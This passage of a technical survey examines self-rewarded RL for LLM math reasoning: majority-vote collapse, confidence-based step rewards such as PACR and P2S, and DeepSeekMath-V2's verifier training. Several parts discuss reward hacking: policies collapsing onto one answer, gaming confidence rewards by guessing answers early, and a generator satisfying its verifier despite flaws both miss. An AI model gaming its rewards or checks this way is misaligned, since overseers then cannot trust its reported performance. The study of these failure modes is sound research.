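To see whether the early gains come from correcting wrong answers, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH500. The reward was the average log-probability, and each run lasted 100 updates, with eight solutions per update. They tracked whether the model's answer was right when it always chose the most probable token, and whether the sample with the highest reward was right.

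On 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was right. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. On the two improved problems, the sample with the highest reward was usually right even though the model's default answer was wrong. The confidence signal therefore contained information that the policy was not yet using, but only on those two problems.

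Sharpening on one problem can also change the answers to others, an effect the theorem leaves out. The team picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, trained the model on each separately, and tested it on the two problems that had improved in the first experiment. Both test answers went from wrong to right, although training was reinforcing errors on the six. This is less surprising given that the model's confident samples on those two were already mostly right, so making the model more decisive in general could have been enough.

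### The number of training problems

Reward hacking depended strongly on the size of the training set. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO with majority voting, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training remained stable on subsets of 32 and 128 problems, but subsets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the model collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32.

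Because the number of updates was fixed, the larger the set, the less often each problem came up.

| Training problems | Average updates per problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

The stable runs were those that trained most on each problem. He et al. suggest that a small set leads to local overfitting, where the policy becomes certain about those problems and changes little otherwise. After 600 updates, the policy trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32.

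They conclude that training on a small test set, as TTRL does, is safe. Training on the 40 problems of AMC supports this, since it raised accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024 without a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suspect that the model soon gives the same answer every time it tries a given problem, and then has almost nothing more to learn from the reward.

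Stable training doesn't make the majority votes correct, though. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a run with Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 in which the share of votes for the majority answer rose much faster than it did in training with true answers, but accuracy did not. Training on a small set of problems seems to prevent the model from collapsing to a single answer for everything, but it can still become certain of a wrong answer to each problem.

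### Training on wrong votes

He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong and received more than 40 percent of 64 votes. During training, which used eight votes per problem, only one or two labels were right at a few early updates, and none were right after 100 updates. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

They present this as further evidence that small sets are safe. But it also makes the early success of majority voting harder to interpret. The labels were almost all wrong, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from learning to finish a solution in the expected format. Some models also improve with random rewards, which suggests the same. When majority voting works as well as true answers early in a run, part of the improvement may not depend on the votes being right.

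### Using collapse to choose a model

This kind of training collapses much sooner in some models than in others. Llama-3.1-8B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's was near zero by step 200. Reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

He and colleagues use this difference to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary RLVR with true answers. Their measure, the *model collapse step*, is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent during majority-vote training. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary RLVR. The collapse step also predicted those gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts and its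 chance in one.

The test can take fairly little compute, because settings that speed up collapse keep the models in roughly the same order. With fast settings, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The team estimates that this took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with true answers.

The collapse steps fall into two clusters, so a strong correlation might mainly reflect the difference between them. Seven models are too few to show how well the measure ranks similar ones. He and colleagues say the measure needs no true answers, but they define it using reward accuracy, which does need them. A version without labels would need a sign of collapse other than the majority reward reaching 1, which also happened in the stable run with 32 problems.

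### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The theorem cannot explain a reward accuracy below 1 percent. Suppose the first majority vote is right on 30 of 100 problems, and training only makes the policy certain of each first majority answer. The policy would then be right on those 30 problems and wrong on the other 70. Every response would earn a reward of 1, and 30 percent of those rewards would be correct. Test accuracy might stop improving, but nothing in the theorem implies that it would fall to near zero or that different problems would end up with the same answer.

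The model also collapsed on a large dataset of 16,384 problems, after training on each problem about once. Repeated sharpening of its answers to the same problem can't be the cause, so what the model learned from some problems must have changed its answers to others.

There is also evidence that the labels change. When Shafayat and colleagues fixed the majority labels to those from the original model, training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated labels. If the same answer won every vote, as the theorem assumes, fixing the labels would have made no difference.

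However, fixed labels do not always prevent collapse. In another check of the theorem, He and colleagues collected eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates on that one batch. The majority reward reached 1, and accuracy on all three test sets dropped to zero. They present this as confirmation that training can reach the optimum in the formula. But the formula describes only the problem being trained on, so it does not explain why accuracy on other problems would disappear. Reusing the same solutions for so many updates may have damaged the model in a different way from the training by Shafayat and colleagues, who kept sampling new ones.

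### Problems that drift together

Ding (2026) proposes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that the model's answers to different problems converge on a common answer because training on each problem updates the same parameters. An update for one problem might slightly raise the probability of answering 0 on every problem. If the updates for many problems favour the same answer, the effect builds up.

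The simplest version has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy's preference on a problem is a logit $z$, the logarithm of the odds of answering plus. A logit of 0 means 50 percent, and a logit of 0.5 means 62 percent. With three samples per problem and a plain REINFORCE update, the majority vote pushes the logit on average by an amount proportional to

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

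where $p$ is the probability of plus. The push always favours the answer that is already more probable. It is zero at 50 percent, strongest at 79 percent, and small again when the policy is nearly certain.

Each logit has a private part and a shared part:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Only problem $i$ changes $u_i$, but every problem changes $v$, which might stand for a general preference for one answer. The coupling $\lambda$ is how strongly $v$ affects each problem. If $\eta$ is the size of an update, the average change in a logit per update is

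$$\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},$$

where $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all the problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second does not, because every update moves $v$, whichever problem it uses.

Suppose the model favours plus on half the problems and minus, equally strongly, on the other half. The pushes on $v$ cancel, and the model becomes more confident in the answer it favours on each problem. Now suppose chance raises every logit by 0.1. The table shows what happens when the model starts out uncertain and when it starts out confident.

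| Starting logits | After the shift | Push on each group | Average push | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 | +0.6 and −0.4 | +0.067 and −0.047 | +0.010 | Grows |
| +2.0 and −2.0 | +2.1 and −1.9 | +0.076 and −0.084 | −0.004 | Shrinks |

Problems the model is uncertain about amplify the shift, because those that lean towards plus now have a stronger effect than those that lean towards minus, while problems it is confident about reduce it. The switch between the two happens at a logit of 1.32, or a probability of 79 percent, where $F$ is at its maximum.

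This sets up a race. Each problem's own sharpening eventually makes it confident enough to resist the shift, but with more problems this takes longer, and the shift has more time to grow. If all the problems start with a logit of size $a$, the shift grows in total by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{F_{\max}}{F(a)}\right)^{\lambda^2N}.$$

For an initial logit of 0.5, $F(a)$ is 0.0576. $F_{\max}$ is 0.0962, so the ratio $F_{\max}/F(a)$ is 1.67. A coupling of 0.1 makes the exponent $N/100$.

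| Number of problems | Growth of the shift |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.67 times |
| 500 | 13 times |
| 1,000 | 170 times |
| 2,000 | 29,000 times |

In Ding's simulations, the model typically collapsed once the growth factor exceeded about 14. Solving for $N$ gives a critical number of about 514 problems, close to the 536 found in simulations with these exact values. Below that number, accuracy stayed near its initial 80 percent. Well above it, the majority reward rose to almost 1, every problem got the same answer, and accuracy fell to 50 percent, the chance level for two answers.

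The critical number is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw reward hacking, but this is not a successful prediction, because Ding chose the coupling and the initial logit for the simulation and did not measure them in Qwen3. The critical number would be 60 with a coupling of 0.28 and 5,750 with a coupling of 0.035. The theory explains why a threshold should exist, but it does not explain why the threshold should lie between 128 and 512.

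It does fit several other results. It predicts that problems on which the policy is already confident won't drift together, and Shafayat and colleagues found no collapse in three passes over the easiest third of DAPO. It also predicts that uncertain models collapse sooner, as the base models in He and colleagues' comparison did.

The theory fits the experiments less well on the number of samples per problem. In the theory, more samples make a collapse less likely, and the critical number of problems rises from about 540 with three samples to 1,557 with 16. But in He and colleagues' experiments, the runs with 16 and 32 samples collapsed, while those with eight or fewer lasted the full pass. More samples may have made the model learn faster, though, so the runs with fewer might have collapsed later.

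Mathematics problems also have far more than two possible answers. Ding extends the theory to several answers, but assumes that each starts as the favourite on an equal share of the problems. In the sucrose example, the model ended up answering 0 even though its working led to 68.4 grams. The theory can explain how a shared preference for 0 would spread, but not how 0 became a plausible answer to problems like that one.

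### A test in a small Transformer

Ding tested the idea in a small Transformer that reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, the versions of the network were 82 to 92 percent accurate. Ding then trained them further on majority votes of three samples.

An ordinary version reproduced the pattern seen in language models. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, and all six did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy less certain, also made collapse more common.

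A second version removed the shared direction by running the network twice, once with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracting one result from the other. This cancels any general preference for one answer but keeps real differences between the halves. This version never collapsed in 168 runs with up to 2,048 problems. When Ding added a strong shared preference back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that this network needs a way to move all its answers together before it can collapse to a single one.

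Predicting which runs would collapse was much harder. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before the self-rewarded training and put them into the simulation. The simulation ranked runs by risk fairly well. When comparing a run that collapsed with one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run 87 percent of the time. But its probabilities were much too low, averaging 46 percent when 71 percent of runs collapsed. Ding also tested whether the simulation could predict if at least half the runs would collapse for each combination of network, settings and training-set size. It was right 71 percent of the time, while always predicting collapse would have been right 73 percent of the time.

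The theory's predictions sometimes fail, partly because they use the couplings' initial values, and the couplings change as a network learns. In some networks, training quickly weakened a second, protective coupling, through which sharpening one problem also sharpens others towards their own answers. The couplings changed little in the ordinary networks, so this doesn't explain their unexpected collapses. One of these networks started out so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared preference, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

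Networks can also drift together without settling on a single answer. When Ding rewarded an ordinary network for balancing its answers between plus and minus, it stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to about 50 percent. It had become confident in a different rule, unrelated to the sums. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so it is unknown whether their couplings are strong enough to produce the threshold that He and colleagues found.

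## Rewarding steps that raise confidence in a known answer

A policy that trains on its own votes can end up answering 0 to every question, because it has no outside information showing that 0 is wrong. RLVR gets that information from an answer key, but normally uses the key only once, at the end of a solution. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses it after every step. Its Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward rewards a step when it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

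Like entropy and self-certainty, PACR's reward is computed from the model's own probabilities, but it favors steps that make the known answer more likely. Suppose the policy misreads the shirt problem and is almost sure of 16.20. Self-certainty would reward it for confidently writing "25 dollars". PACR uses only the probability of the correct answer, 32.40, which falls once the text puts the price at 15 dollars. This works even if the policy doesn't believe the correct answer, as long as it finds 32.40 less likely after a wrong step than after a right one. Because the method needs a reference answer, its reward is not intrinsic.

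### From confidence to advantages

PACR starts a new step at each line break, or at a full stop followed by a space, and merges very short fragments into the step before. After each step it appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and reads off the log-probability of the known answer $y^*$. If $\ell_k$ is that log-probability after $k$ steps, and $\ell_0$ is its value for the bare problem, the gain from step $k$ is

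$$C_k=\ell_k-\ell_{k-1}.$$

Like CoVo's distances, these numbers only require the model to read existing text. *ProcessThinker* (2026) instead scores steps from sampled completions, as *Math-Shepherd* does, and gives the extra sampling as its main limitation.

The simpler version, Sparse-PACR, is a whole-response reward. It takes the share of steps with a positive gain, multiplies it by 0.1, and adds 0.9 times the usual reward for a correct answer. Dense-PACR is a true step reward. It adds up the gains from step $k$ onwards, discounting later ones by a factor $\gamma$, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

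$$G_k=\sum_{j=k}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-k}C_j,\qquad A_k=0.9\,(R-\bar R)+0.1\,\frac{G_k-\min G_k}{\max G_k-\min G_k}.$$

$R$ is the outcome reward, and $\bar R$ is its average over the group. The minimum and maximum cover the same step number in every solution of the group. (Yoon and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

The table applies this to the two shirt solutions and to a third, which gets the discount right but adds 8 dollars instead of 8 percent. The probabilities, which start at 0.20 for the problem alone, are invented. The discount factor of 0.9 is also invented, since Yoon and colleagues don't give theirs.

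| Step | Probability of 32.40 afterwards | Gain | Return $G_k$ | Rescaled | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: discount leaves 30 | 0.60 | +1.10 | +1.51 | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| Correct: tax gives 32.40 | 0.95 | +0.46 | +0.46 | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| Faulty: discount leaves 15 | 0.02 | −2.30 | −2.93 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Faulty: tax gives 16.20 | 0.01 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.70 | −0.23 |
| Third: discount leaves 30 | 0.60 | +1.10 | −1.96 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
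| Third: tax gives 38 | 0.02 | −3.40 | −3.40 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

The faulty discount step now gets more blame than the harmless tax step after it. An answer check alone could not produce this difference, which is small because the step term can change an advantage by at most 0.1. The third solution's correct discount step gets little credit because its return includes the mistake that follows.

The step term is never negative, so when every solution in a group is wrong and the answer check gives no signal, PACR still makes nearly all the sampled steps somewhat more probable, especially those that led towards the right answer. That lets the policy learn from problems it can't yet solve, but it also reinforces parts of wrong solutions.

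### Whether good reasoning raises confidence

Yoon and colleagues checked the premise on solutions from models including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. A larger share of steps had positive gains in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. Among correct solutions, the share was larger in those GPT-5 judged logically coherent than in those it judged spurious. When GPT-5 compared two steps, it also tended to pick the one with the larger gain as more important. In one example, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, had a gain of 4.83, far larger than the gains of the routine algebra steps around it.

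They also offer a proof. Suppose an "oracle" version of the policy can see the answer while it writes the next step $h$. By Bayes' rule, the average gain of its steps is

$$\mathbb E[C_k]=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(h\mid x,y^*,s_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(h\mid x,s_{<k})\big)\ge 0,$$

where $s_{<k}$ stands for the earlier steps. Yoon and colleagues conclude that faithful reasoning does not, on average, lower confidence in the right answer.

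The proof establishes less than that, because a policy that can see the answer might simply write it down, which raises confidence without any reasoning. If the average is taken over steps from the ordinary policy instead, the same algebra gives the negative of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so on average a step lowers the log-probability of the right answer or leaves it unchanged. The average increase therefore depends on choosing steps with knowledge of the answer. Both results also assume that the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule when the answer is in the prompt, which training does not guarantee.

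### Gains over an answer check

Yoon and colleagues trained three models on MATH with eight solutions per problem. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Untrained | Answer check only | Sparse-PACR | Dense-PACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.2 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.5 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 |

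Dense-PACR adds 2.5 to 3 points, but much of this comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where the three models solved three, four and two more problems. Without AIME, the gains are 0.6, 0.4 and 2.1 points. Almost all of the 2.1-point gain comes from Qwen3-4B's 8.2-point improvement on OlympiadBench. Yoon and colleagues report averages over three runs, yet every AIME score matches a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be unlikely for averages.

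The main ablation replaced the rescaling with a baseline that subtracts the average return of the other solutions, so steps with below-average returns get a negative advantage. With this baseline, training went faster at first but then levelled off, and the version without penalties ended higher.

### What is left when the gains are added up

Without discounting or rescaling, the gains over a whole solution cancel:

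$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}C_k=(\ell_1-\ell_0)+(\ell_2-\ell_1)+\dots+(\ell_T-\ell_{T-1})=\ell_T-\ell_0.$$

All solutions to a problem share the same $\ell_0$, so comparing them within a group removes it. This leaves $\ell_T$, the model's confidence in the known answer after the full reasoning, which a method can reward without dividing the solution into steps.

Giving each step only the gains from that point onwards doesn't change much. With $\gamma=1$, the return of step $k$ is $\ell_T-\ell_{k-1}$. The term $\ell_{k-1}$ is already fixed when the policy starts to write the step so, like the baseline in REINFORCE, it can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. Any other effect of the step gains must come from how a method discounts, clips or normalises them.

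Discounting rewards early confidence. Rearranging the sum gives

$$G_k=\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=k}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,j-k}\ell_j+\gamma^{\,T-k}\ell_T\Big]-\ell_{k-1},$$

and the bracket is a weighted average of the confidence from step $k$ to the end. Take two ten-step solutions that both move from 0.20 to 0.95. If the whole rise comes in the first step, the first step's return is 1.56. If it comes in the tenth, the first step's return is 0.60.

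Clipping matters more. The next table gives the probability of the correct answer, 32.40, along three invented reasoning paths. On the direct path, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60 and then 0.95. The second path makes the discount error and corrects it, so the probability falls from 0.20 to 0.02 before rising to 0.60 and then 0.95. The third path finds the right answer and then abandons it, so the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60 and then 0.95 before falling to 0.02.

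| Score | Direct | Corrects an error | Abandons the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all gains | 1.56 | 1.56 | −2.30 |
| Sum of positive gains only | 1.56 | 3.86 | 1.56 |
| Sum of new highs only | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Discounted return of the first step | 1.51 | 1.13 | −1.61 |
| Share of steps with a gain | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Counting only positive gains gives more than twice as much reward for making an error and fixing it as for avoiding it. The share of positive steps, which Sparse-PACR uses, can be the same for a solution that recovers from an error and one that abandons the correct answer. Taking the minimum of the step rewards instead of their sum, as *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes for process reward models, would also prevent the cancellation.

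The natural control for PACR is therefore to combine an answer check with a single reward for final confidence. Yoon and colleagues didn't run this control, so rewarding each step separately may contribute little to their gains.

### Rewarding only a new high

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Process-Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning*, reward a step only if it lifts confidence above every earlier point in the solution. They call this marginal information gain, and have since retitled the paper *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*. With $\ell_k$ now averaged over the answer's tokens,

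$$g_k=\max\Big(0,\ \ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{T} g_k=\max_{0\le j\le T}\ell_j-\ell_0.$$

These gains also cancel when summed, leaving the highest confidence reached instead of the final one. Wang and colleagues prove that inserting a detour below the current high leaves the total unchanged. The plain sum has the same property if the detour leaves later confidence unchanged, so the rule mainly fixes a problem that clipping creates. Its main difference from the plain sum is in the last column of the table, where an abandoned answer keeps its full reward.

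Despite the new title, the default method rewards each response as a whole. It normalises the total reward within the group and applies a single advantage to all the reasoning tokens, with a weight of 0.01. A separate advantage, for answer correctness and required format, applies to the full response with a weight of 1. The method also fine-tunes the policy on its own correct, well-formed solutions.

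A test of the measurement used 225 partial solutions to GSM8K problems, each of which the model finished 32 times. Confidence in the known answer had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the share of successful completions, compared with 0.25 for how far along the solution was. For scoring complete solutions, new highs and the plain difference $\ell_T-\ell_0$ reached 0.671 and 0.670, while the sum of positive gains reached only 0.411, as the algebra suggests. Taking the measurements added about 7 percent to training time in a test with a 3B model.

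But GSM8K problems are short. On a long problem, the model may be unable to get from a good early step to the final answer without writing out the steps between. Its confidence in the answer would then stay low after the good step, even though it would usually reach the answer if it finished the solution.

The ablations used 3B models trained on broad data. The table gives average accuracy on four text benchmarks and four that combine text with images.

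| Training | Text | Images and text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Correct answer and format | 63.9 | 54.2 |
| Confidence after the full reasoning | 60.5 | 49.8 |
| New highs and format, no answer check | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| New highs, answer check and format | 64.9 | 53.0 |
| The same, plus fine-tuning on own correct solutions | 65.1 | 59.0 |

On text, adding a reward for new highs in confidence to the answer check gained one point. On images, it scored 1.2 points below the answer check alone, and the method came out ahead only with the extra fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues didn't test the answer check and fine-tuning without this reward, so the image results don't show that it helped. The full method also beat the answer check on all eight datasets where they trained and tested on the same kind of problem, by 2.2 points on GSM8K and up to 11 on others. Those comparisons also include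 the fine-tuning, and all the results are from single runs.

They attribute the difference between the third and fourth rows to locating progress in particular steps, but that can't be the direct reason because both rewards are single scores for the whole reasoning. A more direct test divided the same total reward among individual steps in proportion to their likelihood. This scored 64.4 on text, against 64.9 for spreading the total evenly. The half-point difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support step-level credit.

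### Comparing with a reference solution

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) extends the idea to questions with free-text answers. The policy receives the question and the known answer and writes several reasoning chains. The method keeps the chain that makes the answer most probable as a reference. It then cuts each ordinary solution into equal pieces and measures how much the text up to each piece raises the probability of some remaining part of the reference, compared with masking that text out. On the shirt problem, "the sale price is 30" would make "30 × 1.08 = 32.40" a more likely continuation, but "the sale price is 15" would not. For the last piece, the score is the log-probability of the known answer.

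Each score measures how good the solution is so far, not how much it changed since the previous piece, so the scores don't cancel out. An early error can lower every later score. But the method averages the scores into one reward per solution, with more weight on later pieces, and uses that reward only when no solution in the group is correct. A failed solution that starts well gets a higher reward than one that goes wrong immediately, but the same reward applies to its good opening and its later mistakes.

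Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on medical questions and on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic and sorting. Three language models judged the answers. On DROP, adding the process reward to the training raised average accuracy from 68.4 to 70.7 percent, and a 3B model improved from 74.4 to 77.3 percent. On the medical questions, the untrained model scored 21.8 percent, compared with 22.4 percent after training without the process reward and 24.3 percent after training with it.

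The ablations on DROP make the gain look fragile. Accuracy fell to 66.2 percent when the method picked the reference chain at random and to 68.0 percent when it weighted all pieces equally, both lower than with no process reward. The second result is hard to explain because the published weights are already nearly equal, at 0.73 for the first piece, 0.88 for the second, and between 0.95 and 1 for the rest. Either the code uses a steeper weighting curve or results vary by a couple of points from run to run.

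### Guesses, detours and memorised answers

A step can raise confidence in the answer by stating it. If the policy opens with "The price is probably 32.40", that sentence gets almost all of the gain, and the calculation that follows gets almost none. The policy has no access to the answer key, so it has to guess, and the scoring rule determines whether guessing increases the average reward. Suppose a guess is right 20 percent of the time and moves the probability of 32.40 from 0.20 to 0.95, while a wrong guess moves it to 0.01. The average raw gain is −2.09, which discourages guessing. If only new highs count, a wrong guess isn't penalized and the average is +0.31. The policy could then list several candidates in turn and get the reward when it reaches the right one. The answer check limits this, since the solution still has to end correctly.

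None of the experiments tests for early guessing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid step earns credit if it makes the reference answer more likely. *P2S* may have another weakness, because the reference chain that makes the answer most probable has a good chance of being one that states it outright.

Wrong reasoning can also raise confidence in the right answer. In the solution whose two errors cancel out, the step that gives 40 − 15 as 30 raises confidence in 32.40 as much as a correct step would. A later check that finds the errors may lower confidence by casting doubt on the 30. PACR would then reduce the solution's reward, while a reward for new highs would stay the same. The solutions GPT-5 called spurious had a lower share of positive gains, which is mild evidence that confidence often changes differently when the reasoning is wrong.

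In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same measurement to penalise steps that contribute little. They found that only 4 percent of steps raised the probability of the answer by more than 0.5. Their method rewards new highs in this probability and penalises correct solutions that are longer than the median correct one, putting most of the penalty on the steps with the lowest gains. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's solutions became 64 percent shorter, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7 to 53.4 percent. Much of the low-gain text was evidently unnecessary for these problems. However, the method gives the largest penalties to steps where confidence drops, including those where the model doubts its work before correcting it.

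If the model has memorised the answer, reasoning can barely raise its confidence. From a starting probability of 0.95, it can add at most 0.05 to the log-probability. Rescaling within the group then enlarges the remaining differences, including noise, to the usual scale. Contamination is a real possibility for PACR, which trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH and tested them on MATH-500, a benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can partly complete from memory. Yoon and colleagues don't report how confident the models were before the first step.

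Wang and colleagues test for a related problem in questions about images, where a model may guess the answer from the wording. They measure confidence in the known answer again with a blank image and lower the reward if confidence hardly changes. This raised average accuracy from 56.1 to 59.0 percent, though a solution still keeps 38 percent of its reward when the image makes no difference. The written reasoning also stays in place for the second measurement, so a solution that accurately copies the numbers from a chart can lose reward because blanking the image then has little effect on confidence. For text, a similar test could delete the 40 dollars from the shirt problem and measure confidence before any reasoning. If the model still assigned 32.40 a high probability, it would probably have memorized the answer.

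## Correcting the self-judge with outside labels and other models

A known answer doesn't help much in rewarding a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the reasoning is in doubt. The model's own assessment is not much more useful. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a model that writes and assesses a proof in the same response tends to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily finds flaws. They therefore used human experts' scores to train a model to grade proofs, then used that grader to train the model that writes proofs.

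### Training a verifier on expert grades

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. For training examples, the team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. If $s$ is the expert's grade and $s'$ is the verifier's, the verifier earns

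$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

as long as its response has the required format.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the reported faults are real. For example, an expert would give 0 to the shirt solution whose two errors cancel out, so that it still ends at 32.40. A verifier that also gives it 0 gets the full reward even if it wrongly reports an error in the tax calculation.

The team's answer was a second check, *meta-verification*. Experts graded a set of the verifier's reports, and another model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades. A report gets 0 if all its faults are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are real. It gets 1 if every reported fault is real, the wording is accurate and the score fits the faults. The verifier's new reward multiplies everything together:

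$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so human grades would have been better evidence.

The second check also ignores missed faults. It is instructed to accept any report that lists no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the comparison with the expert's grade penalises a verifier for missing faults.

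### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

The proof writer, or generator, starts from the verifier's weights. It writes a proof $Y$ and then a self-assessment $Z$ with a grade $s'$ of its own. The verifier, which has by now learned both kinds of checking, grades the proof and reviews the self-assessment. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Y=s,\qquad R_Z=(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z),$$

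where $s$ is now the verifier's grade for the proof.

The generator gets a reward of 1 for a correct proof that it also rates as correct. For a proof with small errors, it gets 0.62 if it describes them accurately and 0.50 if it rates the proof as perfect. For a proof with a fatal error, it gets 0.24 for an accurate description and 0 for a perfect rating. A correct proof gets at least 0.76 even if the generator reports faults that aren't there, so it always gets a higher reward than a flawed proof whose errors are described accurately.

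GRPO's normalisation can cancel the effect of the small 0.24 weight. Suppose all four proofs of a hard problem have fatal errors, and only one response acknowledges that its proof is flawed. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, which GRPO normalises to advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for one correct solution among four. On problems that are too hard for the generator, training therefore mostly rewards honesty about errors. But the advantage applies to the whole response, so the flawed proof that precedes the honest assessment also becomes more probable.

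The verifier is instructed to explain in its written judgement whether each key or doubtful step is right, and the meta-verifier examines the reported faults one by one. But each response gets a single number, so the verifier, meta-verifier and generator are all trained with whole-response rewards. The details about individual steps still help the generator, which can read them when it revises a proof.

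### Repeated checking and competition results

On hard problems, the generator often correctly marks its proof as incomplete but reaches the 128,000-token response limit before fixing it. Shao and colleagues then give it the earlier proof and assessment and prompt it to revise the proof. They repeat this until the generator scores its proof 1 or reaches the maximum number of attempts.

The team tested this on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 32 separate runs per problem. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit on attempts increased from one to eight. For each problem, the proof with the best self-grade also scored well above the average run. However, the team scored the proofs with its own final verifier, using a majority vote of 32 verdicts. The generator had learned to satisfy a verifier of this kind, so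 part of the gain could come from errors that both models overlook.

Mathematical experts graded the competition proofs, which makes those results more convincing. The model produced them with a much larger search, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and checking each proof 64 times. In each round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight assessments of that proof, preferring those that reported faults, and wrote a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks.

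| Competition | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12, and the other with minor errors | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human participant scored 90. The proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs for the others. Its judgement therefore did help distinguish right proofs from wrong ones.

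Much of that information comes from repetition. If a single check finds a certain flaw 10 percent of the time, 64 independent checks have a 99.9 percent chance of finding it at least once. At 1 percent per check, the chance is 47 percent. Extra checks don't help if the model has the same misconception that caused the flaw and never detects the flaw.

### From expert grades to automatic labels

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, and a verifier trained on old proofs needs new examples. Grading these by hand takes longer and longer, so the team automated it:

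1. The verifier assesses each new proof several times.
2. Whenever an assessment reports faults, several meta-verifications vote on whether they are real.
3. If enough of the assessments with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score. If no assessment reports a real fault, it gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all human grading. The method checks each proof more times than the verifier does in a single verdict, so the verifier can learn from the labels to find in one attempt what it used to find only occasionally. The team tries in this way to keep the generation-verification gap open, because it closed in the experiments of Song and colleagues.

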